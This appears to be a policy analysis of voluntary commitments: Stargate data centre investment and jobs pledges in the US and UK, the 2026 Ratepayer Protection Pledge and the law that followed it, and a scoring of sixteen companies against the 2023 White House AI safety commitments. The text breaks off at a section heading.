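A 20-year lease is a stronger commitment than a speech, but Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else wants the campus, Nvidia will reportedly compensate SB Energy. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would cover any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion. This protects SB Energy and so makes the campus more likely to be built, but it does less to keep OpenAI there unless Nvidia can recover the money from OpenAI.

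### How much is running

The pledge, in the form OpenAI gave it from July 2025, implies a price:

$500 billion ÷ 10 GW = $50 billion per gigawatt

This is realistic. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* gives about $50 billion as the cost of building each gigawatt.

Epoch AI's latest figure for Abilene, from 1 November 2026, is 824 megawatts, which is 8.2% of 10 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that is about $41 billion of the $500 billion.

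The 824 megawatts cover only the computing hardware, which Epoch AI calls IT power. Cooling and other equipment bring the campus total to about 1.2 gigawatts. The companies behind Stargate's sites have not been consistent about which figure they report. Oracle has confirmed only six of the eight buildings. On 10 September its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that Oracle had delivered 618 megawatts to the customer. Epoch AI inferred the status of the last two buildings from how long an earlier one had taken.

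| Measure | At Abilene | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that Oracle has confirmed | 618 MW | 6.2% of 10 GW |
| IT power, Epoch AI's estimate | 824 MW | 8.2% of 10 GW |
| Power for the whole campus | About 1,200 MW | 12% of 10 GW |
| Capital cost, Epoch AI's estimate | $31.2 billion | 6.2% of $500 billion |

A fair estimate is therefore between 6% and 12%, after about 44% of the four years. This covers only sites that carry the Stargate name. OpenAI also rents computing from Amazon, Google and others, and some of its 10 contracted gigawatts may already be running in their buildings. Abilene was the only Stargate site operating in April. The site in Milam County, Texas, still had no operating capacity in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026).

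The partners may still meet the target, because data centres produce nothing for the first year or more and then open one building at a time. Epoch AI expected the seven sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 and judged that the partners had enough time. But it expected five of the seven to reach full size only in the last quarter of 2028, which leaves almost no slack before January 2029. Abilene has already run late. Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings there in March 2026, but Cleanview reported that they were still not online in June. Power and cooling faults also took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

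The promise to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" is harder to assess. Epoch AI estimates that the working part of Abilene had cost about $7.8 billion by the end of 2025, almost a year after the ceremony. The partners had surely spent more, since they were also paying for unfinished buildings. They had promised only to begin, so spending even $1 million on the first day would have met the promise if they intended to spend the rest.

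Even the operating figure is uncertain. In its April survey, Epoch AI first put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts, then corrected this to half as much within a week, because two buildings that looked complete from above were apparently not running yet. Outsiders can check a data centre much more easily than a safety test, since they can photograph it from space. If experts can be wrong by a factor of two about Abilene, pledges about what goes on inside a company will be even harder to judge.

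### Jobs promised and jobs counted

Trump did not specify which jobs counted toward his figure of 100,000. OpenAI did so in July 2025, when it estimated that the 4.5 gigawatts of capacity it was developing with Oracle would create over 100,000 jobs, counting permanent staff, short-term construction workers and indirect jobs in manufacturing and local services.

The clearest headcount comes from a press event at Abilene two months later. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, reported a crew of 6,400 workers there. The other figures are forecasts:

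| Date and place | Jobs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, White House | Over 100,000 | Not specified |
| July 2025, 4.5 GW with Oracle | Over 100,000 | Permanent, construction and indirect |
| September 2025, new sites | Over 25,000 | Onsite |
| September 2025, Abilene | 6,400 | Workers at the site |
| 2025, New Mexico site | 2,500 and 800 | Construction over three years, and permanent |
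| August 2026, Ohio campus | 35,000 and 2,500 | Construction, and long-term maintenance |

Eight months after Trump promised jobs "almost immediately", the 6,400 workers at Abilene were about 6% of his figure. Construction at other sites was only starting, so the number of workers has probably risen since.

Permanent jobs are a more useful comparison. The Ohio forecast works out at 250 permanent jobs per gigawatt, and the New Mexico forecast, for a site of about 2.2 gigawatts, at roughly 360. At those rates, the full 10 gigawatts would employ between 2,500 and 3,600 people after construction. The larger totals rely on temporary construction work and indirect jobs. OpenAI's July estimate comes to about 22,000 jobs per gigawatt, six times as many as the construction and maintenance jobs in the Ohio forecast. Indirect jobs can be real, but nobody can count them at the site, so it would be very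 hard to show that OpenAI had failed to create them.

### Stargate UK

The British government presented Stargate UK as part of a £31 billion package of technology investments. The three companies promised up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in north-east England by the end of March 2026. The number could later grow to 31,000. This wording is also loose, because "up to 8,000" sets no minimum and the companies could meet it without installing any chips.

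During the same visit, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement to work together on AI and other technologies. Washington suspended it in December 2025.

In April 2026, just after the date for the first chips had passed, OpenAI paused the project. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited industrial electricity prices in Britain, roughly four times those in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, and regulation, including unresolved questions about AI and copyright. OpenAI did not cite the suspended deal. At Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the main site, nobody had begun construction or applied for planning permission.

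OpenAI's reasons may well be true, but Snyder and Borghard found that explanations of this kind let governments back out of promises with little penalty. How well the reasons justify OpenAI's decision depends on how much had changed since September. A regulatory question still unresolved in April was presumably open when OpenAI made the announcement, and a company planning a data centre would normally check electricity prices first. The Guardian reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. If so, OpenAI may have discovered problems later that it could have found before the announcement.

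OpenAI also had little to lose by pausing the British project. A building at Abilene holds about 50,000 chips and draws 103 megawatts. At a similar rate, all 31,000 British chips would need about 64 megawatts, less than two thirds of what that building draws and well under 1% of OpenAI's American target. The project mattered far more to the British government's plans than to OpenAI's computing supply.

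### The "phantom investments" investigation

The Guardian had begun checking British AI pledges before the pause. In March 2026 its reporter Aisha Down went to Loughton in Essex, where Nscale had said it would have a supercomputer running by the end of the year. Down found a scaffolding yard still in use and no sign of construction.

In September 2025 Nscale said it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying this site, and promised 23,040 Nvidia GPUs there by early 2027. Land records at the time listed a different company as the owner. The government also issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but nobody had signed the contract.

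Nscale may also have had practical difficulties. The Loughton site was cited in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee as an example of how hard it can be to get a connection to the electricity grid. That could explain a delay, but not a press release about a contract that did not exist.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible, admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Its totals, including the £14 billion of private commitments that the government had cited in its January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, relied on companies' own reports. The Guardian called the result "phantom investments".

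"Phantom" is too strong a word for some of the investment. Nscale has customers, and by July 2026 it was investing €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips to a Microsoft campus. In Britain it was going ahead with a smaller project of up to 14 megawatts, with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, at three existing BT sites. Nscale could and did build where power and planning permission were easier to get. The failure was in the government's accounting, because the total can only rise if ministers add pledges when companies make them and never subtract the ones that companies drop.

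### Demand, energy prices and contracts

Other AI companies' sites kept pace with Abilene, which suggests that the White House ceremony did not cause the building there. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Abilene third in November 2026, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, and xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946. Neither was part of Stargate. These estimates are often off by a fair margin, so the exact order could be wrong, but the three sites are clearly of similar size.

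The rest of the industry was spending heavily too. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. By June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Demand for the site next to Abilene also remained after OpenAI, which had made the pledge, withdrew from the expansion there, and Microsoft partnered with Crusoe to take a 900-megawatt site.

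Demand alone doesn't explain what happened in Britain, since OpenAI wanted more computing everywhere. But a company can train or run a model in Texas for customers in London, so it has good reason to build where electricity is cheap. OpenAI and Nscale both put their money elsewhere. OpenAI also dropped a site in Norway, where power is cheap, so electricity prices don't fully explain its decisions either.

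The work already done at each site also made a difference. By April 2026 Oracle had installed billions of dollars' worth of chips at Abilene, and OpenAI had used them to train GPT‑5.5. Abandoning the site would have wasted money and interrupted the work. Nobody had anything comparable at Cobalt Park, so OpenAI could stop the project there with just a statement from a spokesperson.

The Stargate projects give little support to the idea that announcing a pledge itself leads companies to make stronger commitments. In the United States, Stargate went from a statement of intent to contracts and a 20-year lease, which are much more binding, but the partners seem to have signed them because OpenAI needed computing capacity and could not borrow enough to build its own. In Britain, a similar announcement led to no comparable commitment at the main site. Two cases can't settle the matter, particularly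 as the projects differed so much in size.

### The case that the ceremony helped

There is a reasonable case that the White House event helped Stargate. OpenAI invited proposals for land and power ten days later and received more than 300, from over 30 states. OpenAI was already famous, but the president's association with the project must have made it easier for governors and county officials to support. Construction at the six sites besides Abilene began between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, which is quick for projects of this size. The partners credited Trump's policies with helping Stargate move faster than they had expected. They had obvious reasons to flatter him, but the claim may still be true.

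The evidence on permits is mixed. Trump had promised executive orders on energy, but President Biden had already signed one a week before leaving office, to lease federal land for very large data centres. States also make some of the most important decisions. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, needs its own gas plant, and the first permit covered less than half of the power required. Texas stopped approving such permits for two months in the autumn of 2026. It granted one for 2,582 megawatts on 19 November, as Thomas reported in *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing permits for all data centres until the state had new safeguards, and promises made at a ceremony in Washington offer limited protection against such a pause.

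The argument from finance is weaker, because lenders turned OpenAI down after the event. Nvidia's backing did more for the Ohio campus than any speech. Still, the ceremony may have helped to keep the partners talking. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had stood beside the president and named a figure, so a public break-up would have embarrassed all of them. This audience cost could be part of why they kept negotiating through a year of disputes. They may also simply have needed one another, since Oracle wanted a large customer and OpenAI wanted someone else to own the buildings.

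I think the White House event sped up the search for sites and perhaps made the partners somewhat more patient, but didn't cause most of the investment. Even those effects are hard to find for the British pledge.

Publicity gave reporters and researchers a reason to check the pledges. The Guardian went to Loughton because ministers had boasted about it, and Epoch AI tracks Stargate building by building. This scrutiny makes a broken pledge more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't ensure that anyone faces consequences. Two months after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the British government used London Tech Week to announce new investment pledges from the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

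## The Ratepayer Protection Pledge on data centre electricity

The investment pledges of 2025 did not settle who would pay for the power stations and lines that new data centres need. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI made a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for them in full, so that ratepayers, as Americans call a utility's customers, would not bear the costs. Nine months later President Trump signed a binding law on the same subject. State regulators and some senators were working on the problem before the companies signed anything, so the law may not have resulted from the pledge.

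### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

A new data centre can raise the price of generation. In much of the United States, utilities buy power on wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed each hour sets the price for everyone. Suppose a region's existing plants can meet demand at $30 per megawatt-hour and the next plant costs $50. If a data centre makes that plant necessary, every buyer pays $50, including those whose use has not changed.

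A data centre may also need new lines and substations, and utilities normally recover such costs through the rates that all their customers pay. Without new rate structures, household rates could rise by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to a forecast by the consultancy ICF that Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) cite in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from four of the seven signatories.)

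Other customers are worst off if a utility builds for a data centre that closes early or never opens, because they may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate that up to half the large data centre capacity announced for 2026 might not materialise.

A data centre can also lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to cover. In July 2025 Georgia Power froze its rates through 2028 and attributed the freeze to revenue from data centres and manufacturers, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*. The effect on other customers depends largely on the data centre's payment terms.

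### What the companies signed

In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, Trump declared that the companies "guarantee" that data centres will not increase household electricity costs. In the text they accepted, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agree to protect consumers from price hikes, including by taking five steps, but they give no such guarantee. The pledge sets no deadlines, requires no reports and appoints nobody to check compliance. The last two columns of the table below list the bodies best placed to do this checking and the data they would need.

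| Promise | Loose wording | Who could check | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost | Extra supply for the public only "where possible" | Grid operators, state utility commissions | Power contracts, opening dates of plants |
| Pay for all new delivery infrastructure | "Adequate" network upgrade costs | State commissions; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for interstate lines | Utilities' cost filings |
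| Pay separate rates, whether or not they use the power | "Voluntarily negotiate" | State commissions | Approved rates, contracts, payments |
| Invest in local jobs and training | No amounts | Local governments | Payrolls, training records |
| Offer backup generation in shortages | "Whenever possible" | Grid operators | Generator logs from emergencies |

Under the pledge, the power has to come from "new or otherwise additive" plants. A company that buys the output of an existing plant leaves other customers to find power elsewhere. Microsoft's contract with the former Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is restarting, would meet this condition. Amazon's plan for a data centre next to the already running Susquehanna nuclear plant would probably not meet it unless Amazon also paid for new supply. Both deals came before the pledge, as Inside Climate News reported in *Big Tech Signs Trump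 Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*.

If a data centre opens in 2027 and its new power plant in 2031, other customers could face four years of higher prices without the company having broken the pledge. Detecting this requires following each project over time. The Energy Department pressed PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, on this point in an October 2026 filing at FERC. The department argued that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear would help assign the cost of new generation to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

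The cost of a grid upgrade is easy to assign when a new line serves a single data centre, but harder when the line also strengthens the network for a million households, because engineers can defend several ways of dividing the bill. Maryland's ratepayer advocate complained to FERC that PJM charges ordinary customers for transmission projects that data centres made necessary and that do not benefit those customers, according to Howland's *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (2026). If PJM's formula does not charge a signatory for such costs, the signatory could pay every bill it receives and still leave other customers to cover them.

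**Separate rates.** This promise is the easiest to check, because state commissions approve and publish electricity tariffs (utilities' schedules of prices and conditions). But a company negotiates its rates with a utility that may not bargain hard. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Inside Climate News that utilities were not charging data centres the full cost of upgrades because they wanted to attract data centres and profit from the boom.

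**Local investment and backup power.** The pledge gives no amounts, so a company could satisfy the jobs clause by hiring a few local people and running a training course. Grid operators would know whether a data centre had supplied backup power in an emergency, but not whether it could have. Most backup generators burn diesel, so a company could say that pollution limits prevented it from supplying power.

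### The July expansion

On 23 July 2026 Trump extended the pledge to 23 governors, along with utilities and data centre developers. By late 2026 the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page listed more than 300 participants, including Duke Energy, AEP Ohio and two companies that build Stargate sites, Crusoe and SB Energy. The list includes Amazon, which runs Anthropic's New Carlisle site, but not Anthropic itself.

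The White House credits the participants with delivering about 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use, and with protecting 263 million people. The second number seems to be based on where the participants operate, and is not a count of people whose bills turned out lower.

The White House presented the expansion as an answer to sceptics such as The Wall Street Journal, who had doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices. The White House claimed commitments from "every one of them", but the four groups of participants are governors, AI companies, utilities and developers. They do not include the state utility commissions, which approve rates.

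The governors, all Republicans, promised to implement the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". At least two of their states, Texas and Georgia, had not already implemented them in full. Texas had made large users pay the up-front costs of connecting to the grid, but its legislators had rejected a requirement for separate tariffs. Georgia's legislators had considered a bill in 2026 to stop utilities passing data centres' costs to other customers, but did not pass it. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, is not among the 23.

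North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, and attorney general, Jeff Jackson, made the most practical use of the expansion, though neither had signed the pledge. On the same day, they called on the state's utilities commission to make Duke Energy accept the pledge in writing, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Stein, Jackson say NC regulators need to hold Duke Energy to federal...*. A utility can ignore a promise to the White House at little risk, but it needs its state commission's approval whenever it wants to raise rates. Duke expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80% of its new demand, so the pledge's terms matter a great deal in North Carolina.

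### When a data centre closes early

The following example uses invented numbers. A utility spends $200 million on a substation and lines for one 100-megawatt data centre, and plans to recover $10 million a year for 20 years. The data centre pays for four years and then closes, leaving $160 million unrecovered. For simplicity, there is no interest and no other customer takes over the equipment.

Under the pledge alone, the company has promised to keep paying, but the promise is not legally enforceable. If the company pays, other customers owe nothing. If it refuses, the utility will probably ask the state commission to let it collect the $160 million from them instead. A company that wants to build ten more data centres might well pay to protect its reputation with utilities and governors, but a developer whose only site has just failed has much less reason to do so.

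Under a minimum-payment tariff, a company legally owes part of what it promised to pay. Virginia's State Corporation Commission created one in November 2025 for users of 25 megawatts or more. They must sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of generation costs, whether or not they use the power. Under these terms, the company in the example would owe $8.5 million a year for the ten years left on its contract, or $85 million in total. Other customers would cover the remaining 15% for those years ($15 million) and the full cost of the last six years ($60 million).

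| Arrangement | Data centre pays | Others pay | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge alone, company keeps it | $200 million | $0 | 0% |
| Pledge alone, company drops it | $40 million | $160 million | 80% |
| Pledge dropped, minimum payments of 85% for 14 years | $125 million | $75 million | 37.5% |
| Full payment for the upgrade at the start | $200 million | $0 | 0% |

A company that keeps its word therefore protects other customers better than these minimum payments do. If p is the chance that it keeps paying, the expected cost to others under the pledge alone is (1 − p) × $160 million, which is below $75 million when p is above about 53%. But data centres are most likely to close early when their owners are in financial trouble, which is also when the owners are least likely to keep paying.

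Virginia covers this risk by requiring millions of dollars in collateral per megawatt. Even at $1 million per megawatt, the utility in the example would hold $100 million, enough to cover the $85 million if the owner went bankrupt. Ohio's commission goes further on construction costs, which brings it closer to the last row. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, it requires large customers to reimburse the utility for all of those costs.

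### What had changed by December 2026

Most of the existing protections that apply to data centres predate the pledge. Virginia adopted its tariff four months earlier. By 20 February 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills on data centres, including 18 to create a separate rate class for large users. Utility commissions had already held many proceedings on data centres over two years, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer Protection Reality, Part 1*.

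The contracts have the same problem as evidence. Latitude Media found that the White House had taken credit for a handful of deals between utilities and AI companies, all of which predated the pledge. For one of them, a contract with Google, the Michigan utility DTE Energy forecast $1.7 billion in "affordability benefits" over 20 years, an average of $85 million a year. DTE also asked for a $500 million rate increase in 2026. If that is an annual figure, as in most rate requests, the benefits would offset about a sixth of it.

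New signatories also described the pledge as a statement of existing policy. Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a developer that joined in July, wrote in *How Rowan is Honoring the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) that it had signed "to affirm our commitment" to responsible development.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who did not sign the pledge, announced standards in June 2026 that would make developers pay the full cost of new power generation built for them. His administration wants to limit a tax exemption to data centres that meet the standards. The exemption could cost the state over $517 million a year by 2030–31, so companies that failed to comply would lose a valuable tax break.

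Federal regulators moved slowly on the questions the pledge left open. In June FERC declined to take over connecting large users to the grid, a process states have historically run, as Latitude Media reported in *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. FERC also ordered PJM and five other grid operators to defend or revise their rules. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

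PJM had also proposed to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation, which would have partly enforced the pledge's first promise. In October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The grid operators sent FERC further proposals in November, including rules for data centres that bring their own supply.

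Household bills offer little evidence yet of whether the companies are keeping the pledge. PJM holds auctions years ahead to set what it pays power plants to be available. When the companies signed, PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Inside Climate News that even perfect compliance would take at least about two years to affect customers' bills in the region, because the next auction would affect prices only from 2028.

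There is therefore little evidence that the pledge had an effect of its own. It may have strengthened the bargaining position of commissions already negotiating with its signatories, but the best-documented tariffs and contracts would exist without it.

### From the pledge to a federal law

On 11 February, three weeks before the White House ceremony, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill aimed to impose requirements on data centres that would put residential customers first.

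Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, described the pledge as something "which we want to put into statute". In June, two House members, one from each party, introduced the bill closest to it, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September by 417 votes to 3. The bill would only have required state regulators to consider whether users of 100 megawatts or more should bear the extra cost of the infrastructure they need. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" a shift that states had already begun, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

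Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 30 September, arguing that it did not go far enough, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The main complaint was that the bill was voluntary, as reflected in the headline of Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

On the same day, two Democratic and two Republican senators held a news conference to promote a stronger alternative, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

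The act directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper supported by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. If the estimate is roughly right, the companies' public promise to pay in full had still left other customers to cover a large sum.

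### Whether the pledge helped or delayed the law

Klaus and MacCarthy, writing in July 2026, argue that the pledge helped. A year earlier, advocates for data centres were still asserting that rates would fall as more sites opened. By the time the two wrote, the largest AI companies had publicly agreed that they should pay, which made it safer for politicians to support both data centres and protections for customers. Signatories also could not easily oppose a law requiring what they had already promised. The 417 votes in the House fit this account, although it is easy to vote for a bill that only asks regulators to consider something.

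There is also good evidence that some supporters wanted the pledge to replace regulation. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, read it as a sign that the administration preferred "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates". A lobbying group, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, praised it for letting companies decide whether to pay for upgrades at all, though this is hard to reconcile with the pledge's text. Trump said at the signing that data centres needed "some P.R. help".

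Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that the March pledge had done little to comfort voters. One reason may be that electricity bills were only part of the public's objection to data centres. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres, but only 15% of them mentioned energy costs.

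The pledge could have delayed binding rules if the Senate had accepted the Ratepayer Protection Act, since Congress might then have treated the matter as settled. But Democrats held out for more. They could do so because data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections and the new act gave its other supporters something they wanted. The new act mainly speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Data centre developers will pay more for the grid but should get their power sooner, a trade that a company could accept without having made a pledge.

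The pledge probably made the law slightly easier to pass and did not delay it much. Public anger, earlier work in the states and the bargain over permits explain more of the result. But its wording gave politicians a standard that the companies had already accepted, and Guthrie, Stein and Jackson all used it.

The law's effect still depends on how regulators apply it. According to McCarthy's *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (2026), FERC now has a large new workload and has to decide what to do first. The act allows states to adopt further protections but does not require them to. Utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, which will give outsiders some of the data they need to check the companies' promises. The pledge itself never required anyone to publish that data.

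## The 2023 White House commitments on AI safety

President Biden announced the White House commitments with seven companies on 21 July 2023, and about a year later the number had reached sixteen. They are the oldest of the safety pledges and the ones researchers have examined most closely. Outsiders usually know only what a company chooses to publish about its safety tests, whereas state commissions can find out whether it has paid for a substation.

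### What the companies promised

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy);
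4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what each new model can do, where it fails and how people should and should not use it;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first commitment lists fairly specific dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. But as Ee and O'Brien noted, the text does not connect the test results to the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept the commitment. The eighth commitment is so broad that almost any AI company could claim to be keeping it.

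The third commitment had to be acceptable to Meta, which gave away the weights of its models. In *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, Kahn (2023) asked Meta how this practice fitted with its promise. A spokesperson defended open release and pointed to the company's safety tests. Meta did not have to change its policy, because the commitment concerns theft and accidental release. Kahn thought that another leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model would clearly violate the pledge.

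The government's public summaries described broader commitments than the full text contained. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release" and to making sure users know when content is AI-generated. The full text covers only major public releases of certain new models, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it leaves out AI-generated writing. Someone who had read only the summary might blame a company for releasing an untested minor model that it had never promised to test.

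### Which models, and for how long

Under one of the two clauses that limited the pledge, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models above the "current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others as examples of that frontier.

It's unclear whether this threshold was meant to rise as models improved. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers any later model that is better than GPT-4 was then, and there were soon many of these. If the threshold rises with each new release, the pledge covers only models that surpass every model already released, and a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test anything.

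Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, so under the original clause much of the pledge would not have applied to them. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the same company's existing best.

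Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some measure of ability, and a company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 70. The September text covers the new model, but the July text, on the moving reading, does not. Neither text covers a model scoring 75 from the company that already has the 80, even though that model is more capable than the one scoring 70.

The September text also has more qualifications. Companies need to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant" and to share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allow. These allowances are sensible for a company like Salesforce. Still, the second round added companies without strengthening the commitments, apart from changing which models they covered. Apple joined in July 2024.

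Under the other limiting clause, the companies meant to keep the commitments only until there were binding rules on "substantially the same issues". The text does not specify whose rules would count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that a foreign law had ended its promise, and a critic would struggle to prove it wrong.

Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and President Trump later rescinded it. Nobody revoked the commitments, so they outlasted both the order and Biden's administration. But a later administration had no particular reason to complain if a company stopped keeping a promise made to Biden.

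### Scoring sixteen companies

A year after the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell whether the companies would have done the same without the commitments, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*.

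Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check of compliance in October 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the eight commitments. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

For each pair, the researchers looked for evidence in documents that the company had published by 31 December 2024, and did not use press reports or leaks. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and none otherwise. If an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

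Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. This is decent agreement but not close to complete, since two people who each gave points at random to about half the pairs would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the other 117 pairs until they settled on a score for each. They blamed the disagreements largely on vague wording.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce scored 50% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single indicator, so the order at the top means little.

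The gaps between commitments are more informative. Wang and colleagues published every individual score, and the points add up as follows:

| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Points possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 34 | 64 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 11 | 48 | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 11 | 32 | 34% |
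| Marking AI audio and images | 4 | 59 | 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 | 112 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 35 | 64 | 55% |
| Help with major problems | 3 | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 256 | 480 | 53% |

The 92% average for marking audio and images is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce either. The researchers gave them full scores because the commitment did not apply. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of an industry group that develops a shared standard for labelling content.

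### The weakest result

Three indicators concern model weights: whether a company keeps them in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. With sixteen companies, that makes 48 pairs of company and indicator. Wang and colleagues give the overall score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results.

Palantir accounts for the difference. As far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models, so they gave it all three points by default:

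8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%

(8 + 3) ÷ 48 = 22.9%

The lower figure is better because it counts only points for which the researchers found evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. For the other eleven companies, the researchers found nothing that met their standard.

Protecting model weights is important because anyone who steals them can also remove the safeguards. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company that keeps its excellent security secret gets the same zero as a company with no security. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and they have good reason not to describe them in detail to potential thieves.

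Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators. Disclosing that an insider-threat programme exists probably does not help a thief much. Their criticism that the other companies could have disclosed more is fair, but it does not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected.

The average for the whole pledge falls to just under 50% (221 of 445) without Palantir's three pairs and the 32 watermarking pairs for companies with no relevant models.

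### Disclosure and conduct

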